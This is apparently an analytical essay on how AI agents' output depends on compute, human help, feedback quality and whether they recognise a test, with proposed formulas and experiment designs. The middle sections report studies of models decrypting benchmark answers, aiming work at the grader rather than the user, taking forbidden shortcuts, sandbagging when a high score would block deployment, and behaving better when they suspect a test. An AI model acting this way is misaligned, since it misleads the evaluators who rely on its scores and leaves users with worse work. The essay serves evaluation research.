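Suppose the first dollar gives a 50 percent chance of success and a second dollar raises it to 60 percent. The rule is to stop after the first dollar, because the second adds only 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first. But if a solved task is worth $100, the second dollar adds $10 in expected value. The rule makes sense only for an employer with a fixed budget and many similar tasks to spend it on. It also leaves the supervisor's time out of the cost, although Xu and colleagues estimate that separately.

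GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, comes closer to a full account of human cost. Its creators counted the time to review a model's work and the time to redo it if it was not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H

On average, professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task without AI and 109 minutes to review the model's work on one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times as fast as a professional, but its work was good enough only 39 percent of the time. With the time to review its work and redo what wasn't good enough, the expected time per task is about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times.

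By the same formula, using a model saves time only if w is above about 28 percent. If someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing the work, even a model that was always right would make it only 3.6 times as fast, and faster review would then matter more than a faster model. The formula assumes that reviewers never accept bad work and that they redo rejected work from the beginning. Mistaken acceptances would make the real savings smaller, and repairing rejected work would often make them larger.

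### An experiment to trace the joint curve

Researchers could trace the curve by giving the same new problems to people alone, agents alone, and people with agents, at several total budgets. They would also need to vary how the people with agents divide each budget, because the joint curve shows the best division at each total. The budgets would cover wages, tokens, experiments and review, and graders would not know who had done the work.

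Suppose the budgets are $1,000, $4,000 and $16,000, and the pairs spend a quarter, half or three-quarters of the money on people. Adding people alone and agents alone makes five conditions. Thirty attempts at each budget in each condition would cost about $3.2 million and cover only one agent and one kind of problem.

METR considers comparing people with and without AI very informative but difficult to organise, partly because of the cost. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the tasks they most want to use AI for, but the assigned tasks might not resemble their usual work. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout would also prevent most of this, but more people would refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

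Participants would also need practice with agents, since the company's developers gained most of their benefit through accumulated use. If participants practised for months, a newer model could replace the one in the experiment before the results came out. Recruiting heavy users of agents would save that time, but they are the least willing to work without agents and may have lost some of their skill at doing so.

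A smaller experiment could measure what people add without asking anyone to give up AI. Researchers would let agents work on a set of problems until their scores stopped rising, then randomly assign half of the runs to get four hours of an expert's help and the other half to get extra compute costing the same. If the runs with an expert improved more, the joint curve would lie above the agents' curve at that budget.

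## Do agents produce the same output when they know they are being tested?

An agent may notice that it is being tested. A budget curve measured in tests predicts what customers will get only if noticing the test doesn't change the agent's output.

Recognising a test can change an agent's score in three ways. The agent may change its behaviour or effort, which can raise or lower the score. It may recognise the particular benchmark and use answers it remembers from training or finds online, which raises the score but does not help with a customer's problem. Or it may aim for what it thinks the grader checks rather than what the user wants. That raises the score if the agent guesses the grader's criteria correctly, but can lower it otherwise.

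### Separating recognition from its effect

Let q be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test, and d the average number of points that recognition adds. If the agent otherwise works as it would for a customer, then

measured output = (1 − q) · output in use + q · (output in use + d)

measured output = output in use + q · d

If the measured score is 60, q is 0.8 and d is 5, output in use is 56. If recognizing the test lowers an agent's score, d is negative and output in use is higher than the measured score.

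A single score cannot reveal q or d. A score of 60 would also fit a q of 0.4 and a d of 10, or a d of zero and an output in use of 60. Even an evaluator who knew that output in use was 56 would know only that q times d is 4. To separate them, the evaluator has to score the same tasks at two known rates of recognition, q₁ and q₂. If the scores are M₁ and M₂, then

d = (M₁ − M₂) / (q₁ − q₂)

In the example, telling every agent that it is being tested would raise q from 0.8 to 1 and the score from 60 to 61. The change is small because most agents already know. Disguising the test well enough to cut q to 0.2 would lower the score to 57. Both comparisons give a d of 5, but the disguise gives a more precise estimate of output in use. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, that estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points with the disguise and 6.4 points with the announcement.

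The formula assumes that agents never mistake real work for a test. If they did so 30 percent of the time, and this raised their output by the same amount, the measured score would exceed output in real use by only (0.8 − 0.3) · 5, or 2.5 points.

Test recognition can also change how steeply scores rise with the token budget. Suppose agents recognise a test in 20 percent of runs at 1 million tokens and 80 percent at 100 million, because longer runs give them more clues. If recognising the test raises an agent's score by 5 points, 3 points of the measured gain would come from recognition rather than better work. If the recognition rate and its effect on scores were the same at every budget, recognition would change every score by the same amount and leave the gain from extra compute unchanged.

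### How often agents recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from benchmarks and from real chats and coding sessions, and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from an evaluation. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

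AUROC measures only how well a model ranks the transcripts, so an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that q is 0.89. In another part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions, and on average about half of their answers wrongly called the sessions tests. The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5 percent of transcripts from GDPval and a small software benchmark as tests when asked about the motive for the conversation, but more than 89 percent of the same transcripts when asked where the conversation came from. Li and colleagues treat the ability they measure as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

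Estimates of how often models recognise tests are far lower when they count only the cases in which a model mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell benchmark questions from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Yet on an honesty test, only 0.2 to 6.1 percent of responses gave any hint that the model had recognised the test. The strength of the internal signal did not reliably predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19.

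*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from six kinds of measurement that barely correlated with one another. q could therefore be a few percent or a large majority for the same model and test, depending on how researchers measure it. The most useful measure would be the one that best predicts changes in behaviour, but researchers do not yet know which that is.

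Models probably recognize tests more often than they used to. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that internal signs of this recognition rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

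Much of this evidence comes from safety tests, and models may think differently about capability tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the reasoning of the company's o3 model during training that focused on capabilities. They report that the share of responses in which o3 identified the task as an alignment test, meaning a check on whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. However, o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight on both kinds of test as training went on, including on hard engineering tasks.

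In real use, agents rarely reasoned that they were being tested. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT responses. If agents' stated reasoning is a fair guide, they seldom mistake real work for a test, and the frequent false alarms in *EvalDetectBench* arose partly because the question itself suggested a test.

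### When an agent finds the answers

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a clear case of an agent recognising a particular benchmark. Anthropic had teams of agents answer BrowseComp's 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, and the agents got 11 of the answers from material about the benchmark. In most of these cases, they came across leaked answers in papers or blog posts while searching the web. But in two runs the model suspected it was being tested, identified BrowseComp, found its code and decrypted the answers.

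Anthropic then blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. The agents still solved eight of them, so the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Agents had used leaked answers on 0.9 percent of problems (q), and the leaks raised the success rate on those problems by 27 points (d), for a total effect of 0.24 points. The two runs in which the model identified the benchmark could account for at most 0.16 points, assuming it would otherwise have failed both problems.

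This is good evidence that leaked answers had little effect on one benchmark, but the correction covers only the cases Anthropic found. An improved search later found three cases the company had missed in its single-agent results. Answers memorized in training would be harder to catch, because the agent might never open a suspicious page. Agents with larger budgets also have more time to find leaked answers, so leaks could affect their scores more.

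### Aiming at the grader

A model that learns by trial and error gets a reward when an automatic grader passes its work. It may learn to do what the user wants, or to do what it predicts will pass. Both usually lead to the same behaviour in training, so an evaluator can tell them apart only when the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred a behaviour and that users or developers preferred its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

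gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

The gap would be positive for a model that followed the grader, negative for one that followed users or developers, and zero for one that ignored both.

The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test and act as it thought the evaluator wanted. They also had to give the grader an opponent, because models in early trials that learned only one party's preference often assumed that others shared it. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified that party every time on short Python tasks.

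They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of training, all before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader valued finishing | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
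| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's output depended much more on the grader's apparent preferences. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to match the grader's preferences more often on neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

If a grader checks only whether the agent finished, an agent that breaks its promise scores higher, and the supervisor gets worse work than the score indicates. The size of d therefore depends on how far the grader's criteria differ from the user's. If they matched perfectly, trying to satisfy the grader would do no harm as long as the agent worked the same way when there was no grader. The false positives that maintainers found in AI-written code show that the difference can be large.

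These results show that training can make a model focus more on its grader, but they do not give a value of d for capability scores. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the researchers measured honesty and coding style, not task performance. Closer evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment that Højmark and colleagues describe. Weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training, which suggests that this representation had been raising its scores. But training rewards may not change by the same amount as scores on a new benchmark.

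### Effects on safety behaviour

Researchers who alter a model's recognition of being tested have mostly done so to study safety behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its developers or agrees to a harmful request. One method is steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models acted covertly against instructions more often when researchers removed this recognition and less often when they added it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour after the company suppressed one such pattern. Both results suggest that some models behave better when they recognise a safety test than they would in use.

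Recognizing a test can also have the opposite effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that models may agree to harmful requests more readily if they think nothing real is at stake. The effect also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits.

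Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially, raising them if the description was correct and lowering them if it was wrong.

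An average d near zero can therefore hide large effects. Let c be the share of agents that guess the purpose of a test correctly after recognising it. Then

d = c · gain from a correct guess − (1 − c) · loss from a wrong one

If a correct guess about a test's purpose adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 10, the average effect, d, is zero when half the guesses are right and −5 when only a quarter are. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also stated a wrong purpose most often, which fits this explanation.

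*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that also changed what agents knew. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

If Fable 5.2 had already recognised the test in half of its runs without the added line, and always recognised it with the line, its shortcut rate in the runs where it did not recognise the test would be 61 percent. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and that hint may have caused part of the drop in the shortcut rate. The comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

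Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes rewriting prompts to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, then comparing the answers to the two versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes starting from real customer conversations with personal details removed. Both methods could provide a second value of q, but rewriting a capability task might also make it easier or harder, which would look like an effect of recognition.

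Companies more readily report how often models recognise tests than what effect this has. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found internal signs that recognition had influenced a substantial choice in 43 percent of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

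### Telling an agent its budget and scoring rule

Knowing the budget can change an agent's output even if the agent does not suspect a test. Suppose it can choose between a safe method that gains 10 points in the first hour and nothing afterwards, and an ambitious one that gains nothing for seven hours and 40 points in the eighth. An agent that knows its time limit will choose the safe method for a one-hour run and score 10, and the ambitious one for an eight-hour run and score 40. An agent that does not know may choose the safe method both times and score 10 in each run. The first agent's score would then rise steeply with the time limit while the second's stayed flat, although the two agents have the same abilities.

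The effect on real agents is uncertain. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro how many tool calls remained raised its accuracy on BrowseComp by about 2 points. But many agents stop long before their deadline and seldom mention the time when they do, so stating a limit may not be enough to change their plans.

The scoring rule affects how willing an agent should be to take risks. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and no answer earns nothing, the agent should answer only if its chance of being right is above

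k / (1 + k)

If a mistake loses 1 point, an agent should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, so an agent that is 60 percent sure should answer. If a mistake loses 4 points, the threshold rises to 80 percent and the same agent should decline. A test without penalties rewards guessing, so it may be a poor predictor of what the agent would do for a customer who finds mistakes expensive.

Telling an agent the deadline, the budget and the consequences of a mistake makes a test result more realistic if customers would also provide this information, but the result becomes less realistic if the agent gets details of the grader that a customer would not have.

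Telling an agent its limits and rules can also reveal that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that on GDPval, explicit signs of an evaluation were often enough for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to conclude that they were being tested, while GPT-5.4 gave more weight to whether the task was realistic. If an agent scores higher after an evaluator adds a scoring rule, it could therefore have planned better or recognized the test. Wording the rule as a customer's instructions would reduce this problem.

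What a model is told about the consequences of its score also affects its behavior. In an experiment described on OpenAI's blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 in one version of a test that a high score would block its deployment, and in another that a low score would. During training, reasoning about being in a test increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in a minority of such runs. Ordinary capability tests rarely give a model a reason to do badly.

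### Is the effect on capability scores small or unknown?

The best evidence that the effect is small is the BrowseComp correction, which changed the score by a quarter of a point. Further evidence is that o3 never described capability tests as alignment tests, and that simply announcing a test made no significant difference in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

This evidence does not show that agents put as much effort into capability tests as into real work. The BrowseComp correction removed leaked answers but did not adjust for any change in effort. An agent can recognise a capability test without mistaking it for an alignment test, and o3's reasoning about graders increased on engineering tasks. Hsu and Arnesen measured how agents responded to warnings and obstacles, which may be a poor guide to how well they write code or prove theorems.

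It is also risky to assume that the effect is small, because agents often recognise tests. If they recognise 80 percent of tests and recognition changes their score on those tests by only 5 points (d), the overall score changes by 4 points, which is as large as many of the differences between harnesses. The evidence supports a small effect only for leaked answers on one benchmark. The effects of changes in effort and of tailoring work to the grader on capability scores are unknown, and even their direction could vary between models and tasks.

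The direction of an error in measuring an agent's abilities matters as well as its size. A company that overestimates an agent may waste money on it. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating the agent is worse because a developer could then release it without adequate safeguards or monitoring, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns.

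## What data would be needed to estimate the function

Most experiments on agents vary one or two inputs and hold the rest fixed, so they cannot show how the return on compute depends on all the other inputs. To estimate the whole function, researchers need an equation that contains all five inputs. They also need runs in which an experimenter, not the agent or its user, set each input's level.

### An equation to estimate

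Let B be log₁₀(budget/$30), which is 0 at a budget of $30 and 1 at $300. H is the hours of human help, F is the false positive rate of the agent's feedback, and A is 1 if the evaluator announces a test and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of success, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a workable model is

log-odds = task + model + tools + b₁B + b₂B² + hH + fF + aA + B · (m + k + uH + qF + rA) + sHF

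"Task", "model" and "tools" are constants with a separate value for each task, model and tool set. The slope b₁ is the gain from more budget near $30, and b₂ shows how that slope changes at larger budgets. The terms in brackets let the slope depend on the model (m), the tool set (k), human help (u), feedback errors (q) and the announcement (r). The last term, s, lets human help make up for poor feedback. A hidden, more accurate check has to determine success, because otherwise mistakes in the feedback would raise the score.

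| View | Effect of budget | Human help and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Output keeps rising with compute | b₁ positive, b₂ near zero, m larger for newer models | u and q small |
| Agents reach a ceiling before people do | b₂ negative, slope near zero at large budgets | h positive, u zero or negative |
| The scarcest input sets the output | Slope near zero without help and good feedback | u positive, q negative |

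In the apple-picking model, u is zero or negative because people and agents can find the same improvements. A negative b₂ could mean that scores are approaching a ceiling or only that gains are shrinking. To distinguish the two, researchers should fit a second equation with an explicit ceiling, leave the largest budget out of both fits, and see which equation better predicts the scores at that budget.

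The estimated interaction between inputs also depends on the scale used to measure success. Suppose an agent succeeds 10 percent of the time, and that more budget and more help each triple its odds of success. Either one alone raises the success rate to 25 percent, and both together raise it to 50 percent. The gain from both is 40 percentage points, while the separate gains add up to only 30, so a buyer would call the inputs complements even though the interaction coefficient u is zero. Researchers should therefore report predicted success rates as well as coefficients.

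### Why ordinary logs mislead

AI companies already have records of far more runs than researchers could afford in any experiment. But agents and users chose how much time and compute to use on those runs, and they tend to use more on harder tasks.

Suppose raising the budget from $1 to $10 lifts success from 80 to 90 percent on easy tasks and from 20 to 40 percent on hard ones. If 64 percent of the $1 runs and 36 percent of the $10 runs are on easy tasks, about 58 percent of runs succeed at each budget. Spending and success would then look unrelated in the logs, even though more money helps on both kinds of task.

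Economists have long had this problem with companies. In 1944, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews pointed out that managers choose inputs based partly on what they know about their firm's productivity, which a statistician cannot see. If farmers with better soil hire more workers, a simple regression attributes some of the soil's contribution to the workers, making labor look more productive than it is. With agents the bias often runs the other way, because harder tasks get more time and compute, which makes those inputs look less productive than they are.

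In 1996, Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed a partial solution in a study of American telecommunications equipment makers. They used each plant's investment as a proxy for its unobserved productivity and corrected for plants that had closed. An agent's own forecast of how many tokens a task will take might be a similar proxy, though a weak one. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that such forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

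Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Issues that used more tokens had lower success rates. When each model's four runs on the same issue were ranked by token use, success rose slightly from the lowest run to the second-lowest and then levelled off. The runs that used more tokens often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty, but another bias remains. An agent that succeeds usually stops, while one that is stuck keeps using tokens, so the outcome affects token use as well as the reverse. In an experiment with random token limits, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) had the model qwen3-coder-30B repair 136 short Python programs, four times each under every condition. With only a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, the model succeeded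 in 73.5 percent of runs. Of those 544 runs, 136 reached the limit, which would account for nearly all of the 144 failures. In the logs, therefore, the runs that used the most tokens are the ones that failed, yet a cap of 1,532 tokens lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. On 18 other programs, caps that allowed about one, two and four attempts gave success rates of 63, 71 and 82 percent.

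Two benchmark papers from 2026 report almost no correlation between effort and score, but in both, the agents chose how much effort to make. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 software tasks. Within each model, the correlation between the number of steps in a run and its score was between −0.15 and +0.17. These figures seem to pool easy and hard tasks.

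In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, with no time limit. They compared pairs of runs using Somers' D, the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. When they compared one agent's runs on different papers, D was between −0.06 and −0.02, depending on the grading rubric. When they compared different agents' runs on the same paper, D was about −0.3, largely because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Each agent wrote only one follow-up to each paper, so the data cannot show what happens when the same agent works longer on the same problem.

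The result is very different when researchers assign the time. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must write a new task for training another model, which must be able to solve it sometimes but not always. When the researchers raised the time limit for the agent Kimi K3 from 45 to 180 minutes, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 out of 1. Spending per run rose from $2.23 to $7.62, which implies an elasticity of score with respect to spending of about 0.88 (ln 2.94 / ln 3.42). The cost per usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62.

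The extra time probably helped because an agent can learn how hard its draft is only by having the other model attempt it, and it then has to revise the draft and test it again. If so, the benefit of more time depended on accurate feedback. But the 180-minute runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so Luo and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction. The randomised caps are clearer evidence that a larger budget increases success, though on much smaller tasks.

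### Runs that end before the outcome is known

Even with random budgets, some runs hit their limit before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. Statisticians call such runs censored. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which the model Qwen3-8B attempted a mathematics problem several times. One response was right after 1,478 tokens, another was wrong after 3,032, and a third was unfinished when it reached the cap of 4,096.

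Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 200 times, half with a cap of 1 million tokens and half with a cap of 2 million. During the first million tokens, 60 runs submit a right answer, 40 submit a wrong one, and 100 remain unfinished. The lower cap stops 50 of the unfinished runs. Of the 50 that continue, 20 submit a right answer and 10 submit a wrong one during the second million.

| Treatment of the data | Estimated success by 2 million tokens |
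|---|---|
| Count capped runs as failures | 40% |
| Drop capped runs | 62% |
| Treat wrong answers as unfinished runs | 58% |
| Track right and wrong endings separately | 50% |

The last row is correct. The agent finishes correctly in the first million tokens 30 percent of the time, is still working half the time, and then succeeds in 40 percent of the runs that continue, so the total is 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.4. In general, if r(j) and w(j) are the chances that a run still working at the start of interval j ends with a right or a wrong answer during it, then

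S(j) = S(j − 1) · (1 − r(j) − w(j))

success by interval n = the sum of S(j − 1) · r(j) from j = 1 to n

S(j) is the share of runs still in progress after interval j, and S(0) is 1. The second formula is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. A capped run counts in every interval it completed and then leaves the calculation, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how it would have ended.

Jiang and colleagues use a continuous version of this method to predict success at any budget up to the cap. They use separate rates for right and wrong endings, and both rates depend on the question and the model. An evaluator can also use the inputs of the larger equation to predict these rates. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, fits a logistic regression to the chance that an agent ends its episode at each step, given that it has not already ended. If an evaluator fit separate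 regressions for right and wrong endings, the coefficients would show how budget, help and feedback affect each.

These methods assume that reaching a cap gives no other information about how a run would have gone. This holds when every run of a task has the same fixed cap, but not when the runs that hit it are dropped, because those are the longest runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran 84 runs that had reached a step or output limit, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, about a tenth of that model's runs. The model's true relationship between effort and score could therefore differ from the one they reported.

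A run that hits its budget cap would not necessarily have succeeded with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that one model reached its token limit on about 81 percent of the cyberattack tasks it failed, yet much larger budgets barely improved its success rate. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) let agents exceed the budget on 21 runs that the limit had originally cut short. The number of runs that fell below their comparison score went from 48 of 60 to 47.

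Runs in which the agent quits early need different treatment, because an agent may quit for reasons related to its chance of success. Treating these runs as ordinary censoring would assume that agents quit at random, which is unlikely given how often they stop just after handing in work. If the customer would receive whatever the agent had when it quit, the evaluator should score that as the outcome. To estimate what the agent could do if told to continue, the evaluator has to randomly choose some of the runs in which it quit and prompt it to go on.

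### A design with 90 cells

A full experiment could use budgets of $3, $10, $30, $100 and $300, three tool sets, and zero, one or four hours of an expert's help. It would also vary whether the feedback accepts 0, 5 or 20 percent of incorrect answers, and whether the evaluator announces a test. That makes 5 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 2 = 270 combinations for each task and model.

Most of those cells are unnecessary. The numbers to estimate are one average, 11 effects of single inputs and 46 interactions between pairs of inputs, for a total of 58. The other 212 numbers that the full set of cells could estimate describe interactions among three or more inputs, which are often small. A fractional design runs only some of the cells, chosen so that the 58 numbers can still be estimated separately.

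The table shows one way to choose 9 of the 27 combinations of tools, help and feedback. Each entry is a false positive rate, and each rate appears once in every row and column.

| Tools | No help | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| With search | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| With an elaborate harness | 20% | 0% | 5% |

Raising every rate in the first square by one level, and changing 20 percent to 0, gives a second square. Repeating this on the second square gives a third. The evaluator uses one square for each of the ten combinations of budget and announcement. For example, the five budgets could use squares 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2 when unannounced, and squares 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1 when announced. The resulting 90 cells are enough to estimate every pairwise interaction.

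If money runs short, the experiment should still estimate the interactions between compute budget and each other input, and between human help and feedback, since a person can spot a wrong answer that the tests accept. The model should also include the three-way interaction between compute budget, human help and feedback, because if output depends on the scarcest input, more compute might help only an agent that has both human help and feedback. The 90 cells are enough to estimate this term.

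The model's interaction with the tool set matters too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. The models scored within 5 points of each other in every harness, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Running every pair of model and harness several times, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does, separates their interaction from the variation between repeated runs. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) has already run a complete design on a small scale, testing all eight combinations of a translation model, compiler feedback and search.

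The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grading software accepts, is hard to control. The evaluator can set it by using tasks with known answers and having the software accept some wrong ones. The software must give the same verdict whenever the agent submits the same answer. If it decided afresh each time, with a 5 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer, an agent that submitted one wrong answer 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting it accepted. Real tests also tend to miss particular kinds of mistakes, which agents can learn to exploit, so some runs should use real test suites with measured error rates.

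An announcement changes only how likely the agent is to recognise a test, and the added sentence may have its own effect. In the program-repair experiment, Nabi and colleagues found that telling the model its budget raised success by 4.4 points compared with adding nothing, while adding a sentence that did not mention the budget raised it by 7.2 points. Without the second comparison, they would have concluded that knowing the budget helped. TheSentence without the budget described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, so its effect could also come from the model recognising a test. Unannounced runs therefore need several versions of an added sentence that matches the announcement in length and does not suggest a test.

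### What the experiment would cost

The evaluator could test two models on 54 tasks, running each model in 30 of the 90 cells on each task, so that every cell covers 18 tasks per model. If agents spend their whole budgets, a run would cost $89 on average, plus 1.67 hours of expert help at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for NanoGPT contestants.

| Design | Runs | Expert hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
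| All 270 cells on every task | 29,160 | 48,600 | $9.9 million |
| 90 cells, 30 on each task | 3,240 | 5,400 | $1.1 million |
| One $300 run scored at all five budgets | 648 | 1,080 | $360,000 |

People account for about three-quarters of the cost of the 90-cell design. Each task needs 40 assisted runs, and an expert who has helped with a task already knows it, so the evaluator would have to recruit at least 40 experts. Reducing the help to 15 minutes and one hour would cut the total to about $490,000, but would make any effect of human help smaller and harder to detect.

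The cheapest design records each agent's latest answer as its spending passes $3, $10, $30 and $100, and distributes all 54 combinations of the other inputs across the tasks. Experts would have to help early so that their help could affect every score. The results would be distorted if agents plan around their spending limit, and a few separate runs with small budgets would show whether they do.

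Even a $1.1 million experiment would give fairly imprecise estimates. To test whether human help makes extra compute more useful, the evaluator could measure the gain from raising the compute budget, both with no help and with four hours of help. With 432 runs in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference between those gains is about 5 percentage points, so the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of around 14 points. It could detect the effect of help if extra compute added 5 points without help and 20 with it, but would probably miss it if extra compute added 5 points without help and 10 with it. Continuous scores would usually provide more information than pass/fail results.

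### What each run should record

Researchers can answer many questions about budgets after the fact if they keep enough detail.

| Subject | Record |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Exact task wording, model and harness versions, date |
| Budget | Amount assigned, what the agent knew of it, spending over time on tokens, tools and experiments |
| Output | Every submission, its time, the feedback it received and its hidden score |
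| Human help | Minutes, timing, content and wage, including time spent reviewing |
| Awareness | Assigned condition and any sign that the agent recognised a test |
| Ending | Solved, wrong answer, agent quit, time or token limit, or technical fault |

The data should include the wording of each task, because a clearer description can make a task both cheaper and easier, which would make low spending look like a cause of success. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measures how wording affects spending by varying the description of the same coding tasks, from raw test output to a description that gives the agent the fix.

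The reason each run ended needs to be recorded carefully, because an agent that seems to have decided to stop may have stopped by accident. Zheng and colleagues found that in about 11 percent of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, the agent had announced a next step and then stopped, written a tool command as plain text, or waited for approval from an absent user. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) sorts its runs into successes, time limits, step limits, wrong submissions and other endings, but some of the time limits had to be inferred.

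Existing datasets cover parts of this list. Zheng and colleagues describe EdgeBench, a set of 51 long tasks with a harness that prevents agents from stopping early.

| Dataset | Useful content | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified runs by Bai and colleagues | Full records of four runs per model and issue | Agents chose their spending |
| Program repair by Nabi and colleagues | Random caps, control sentences, token records for 5,835 runs | Very short tasks, small models |
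| *Into the Unknown* | Full records of long research projects | One run per agent and paper |
| AutoLab | Scores for 95% of agents' saved versions, reasons for ending | Same assigned budget for all runs of a task |
| FrontierSWE | Times and scores of submissions | Complete scores for only 724 of 1,517 runs, no reasons for ending |
| EdgeBench | Scores from 2 to 12 hours | Only averages over tasks |

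None of these datasets varies human help or the error rate of feedback. McFadyen and colleagues compared only perfect feedback with no feedback, and most real tests fall between the two.

Only AI companies can supply some of the missing data. They can observe real use, where agents rarely identify the task as a test, and they can run models before release. They also know what inference costs them and could record how long their own researchers spend directing and checking agents.

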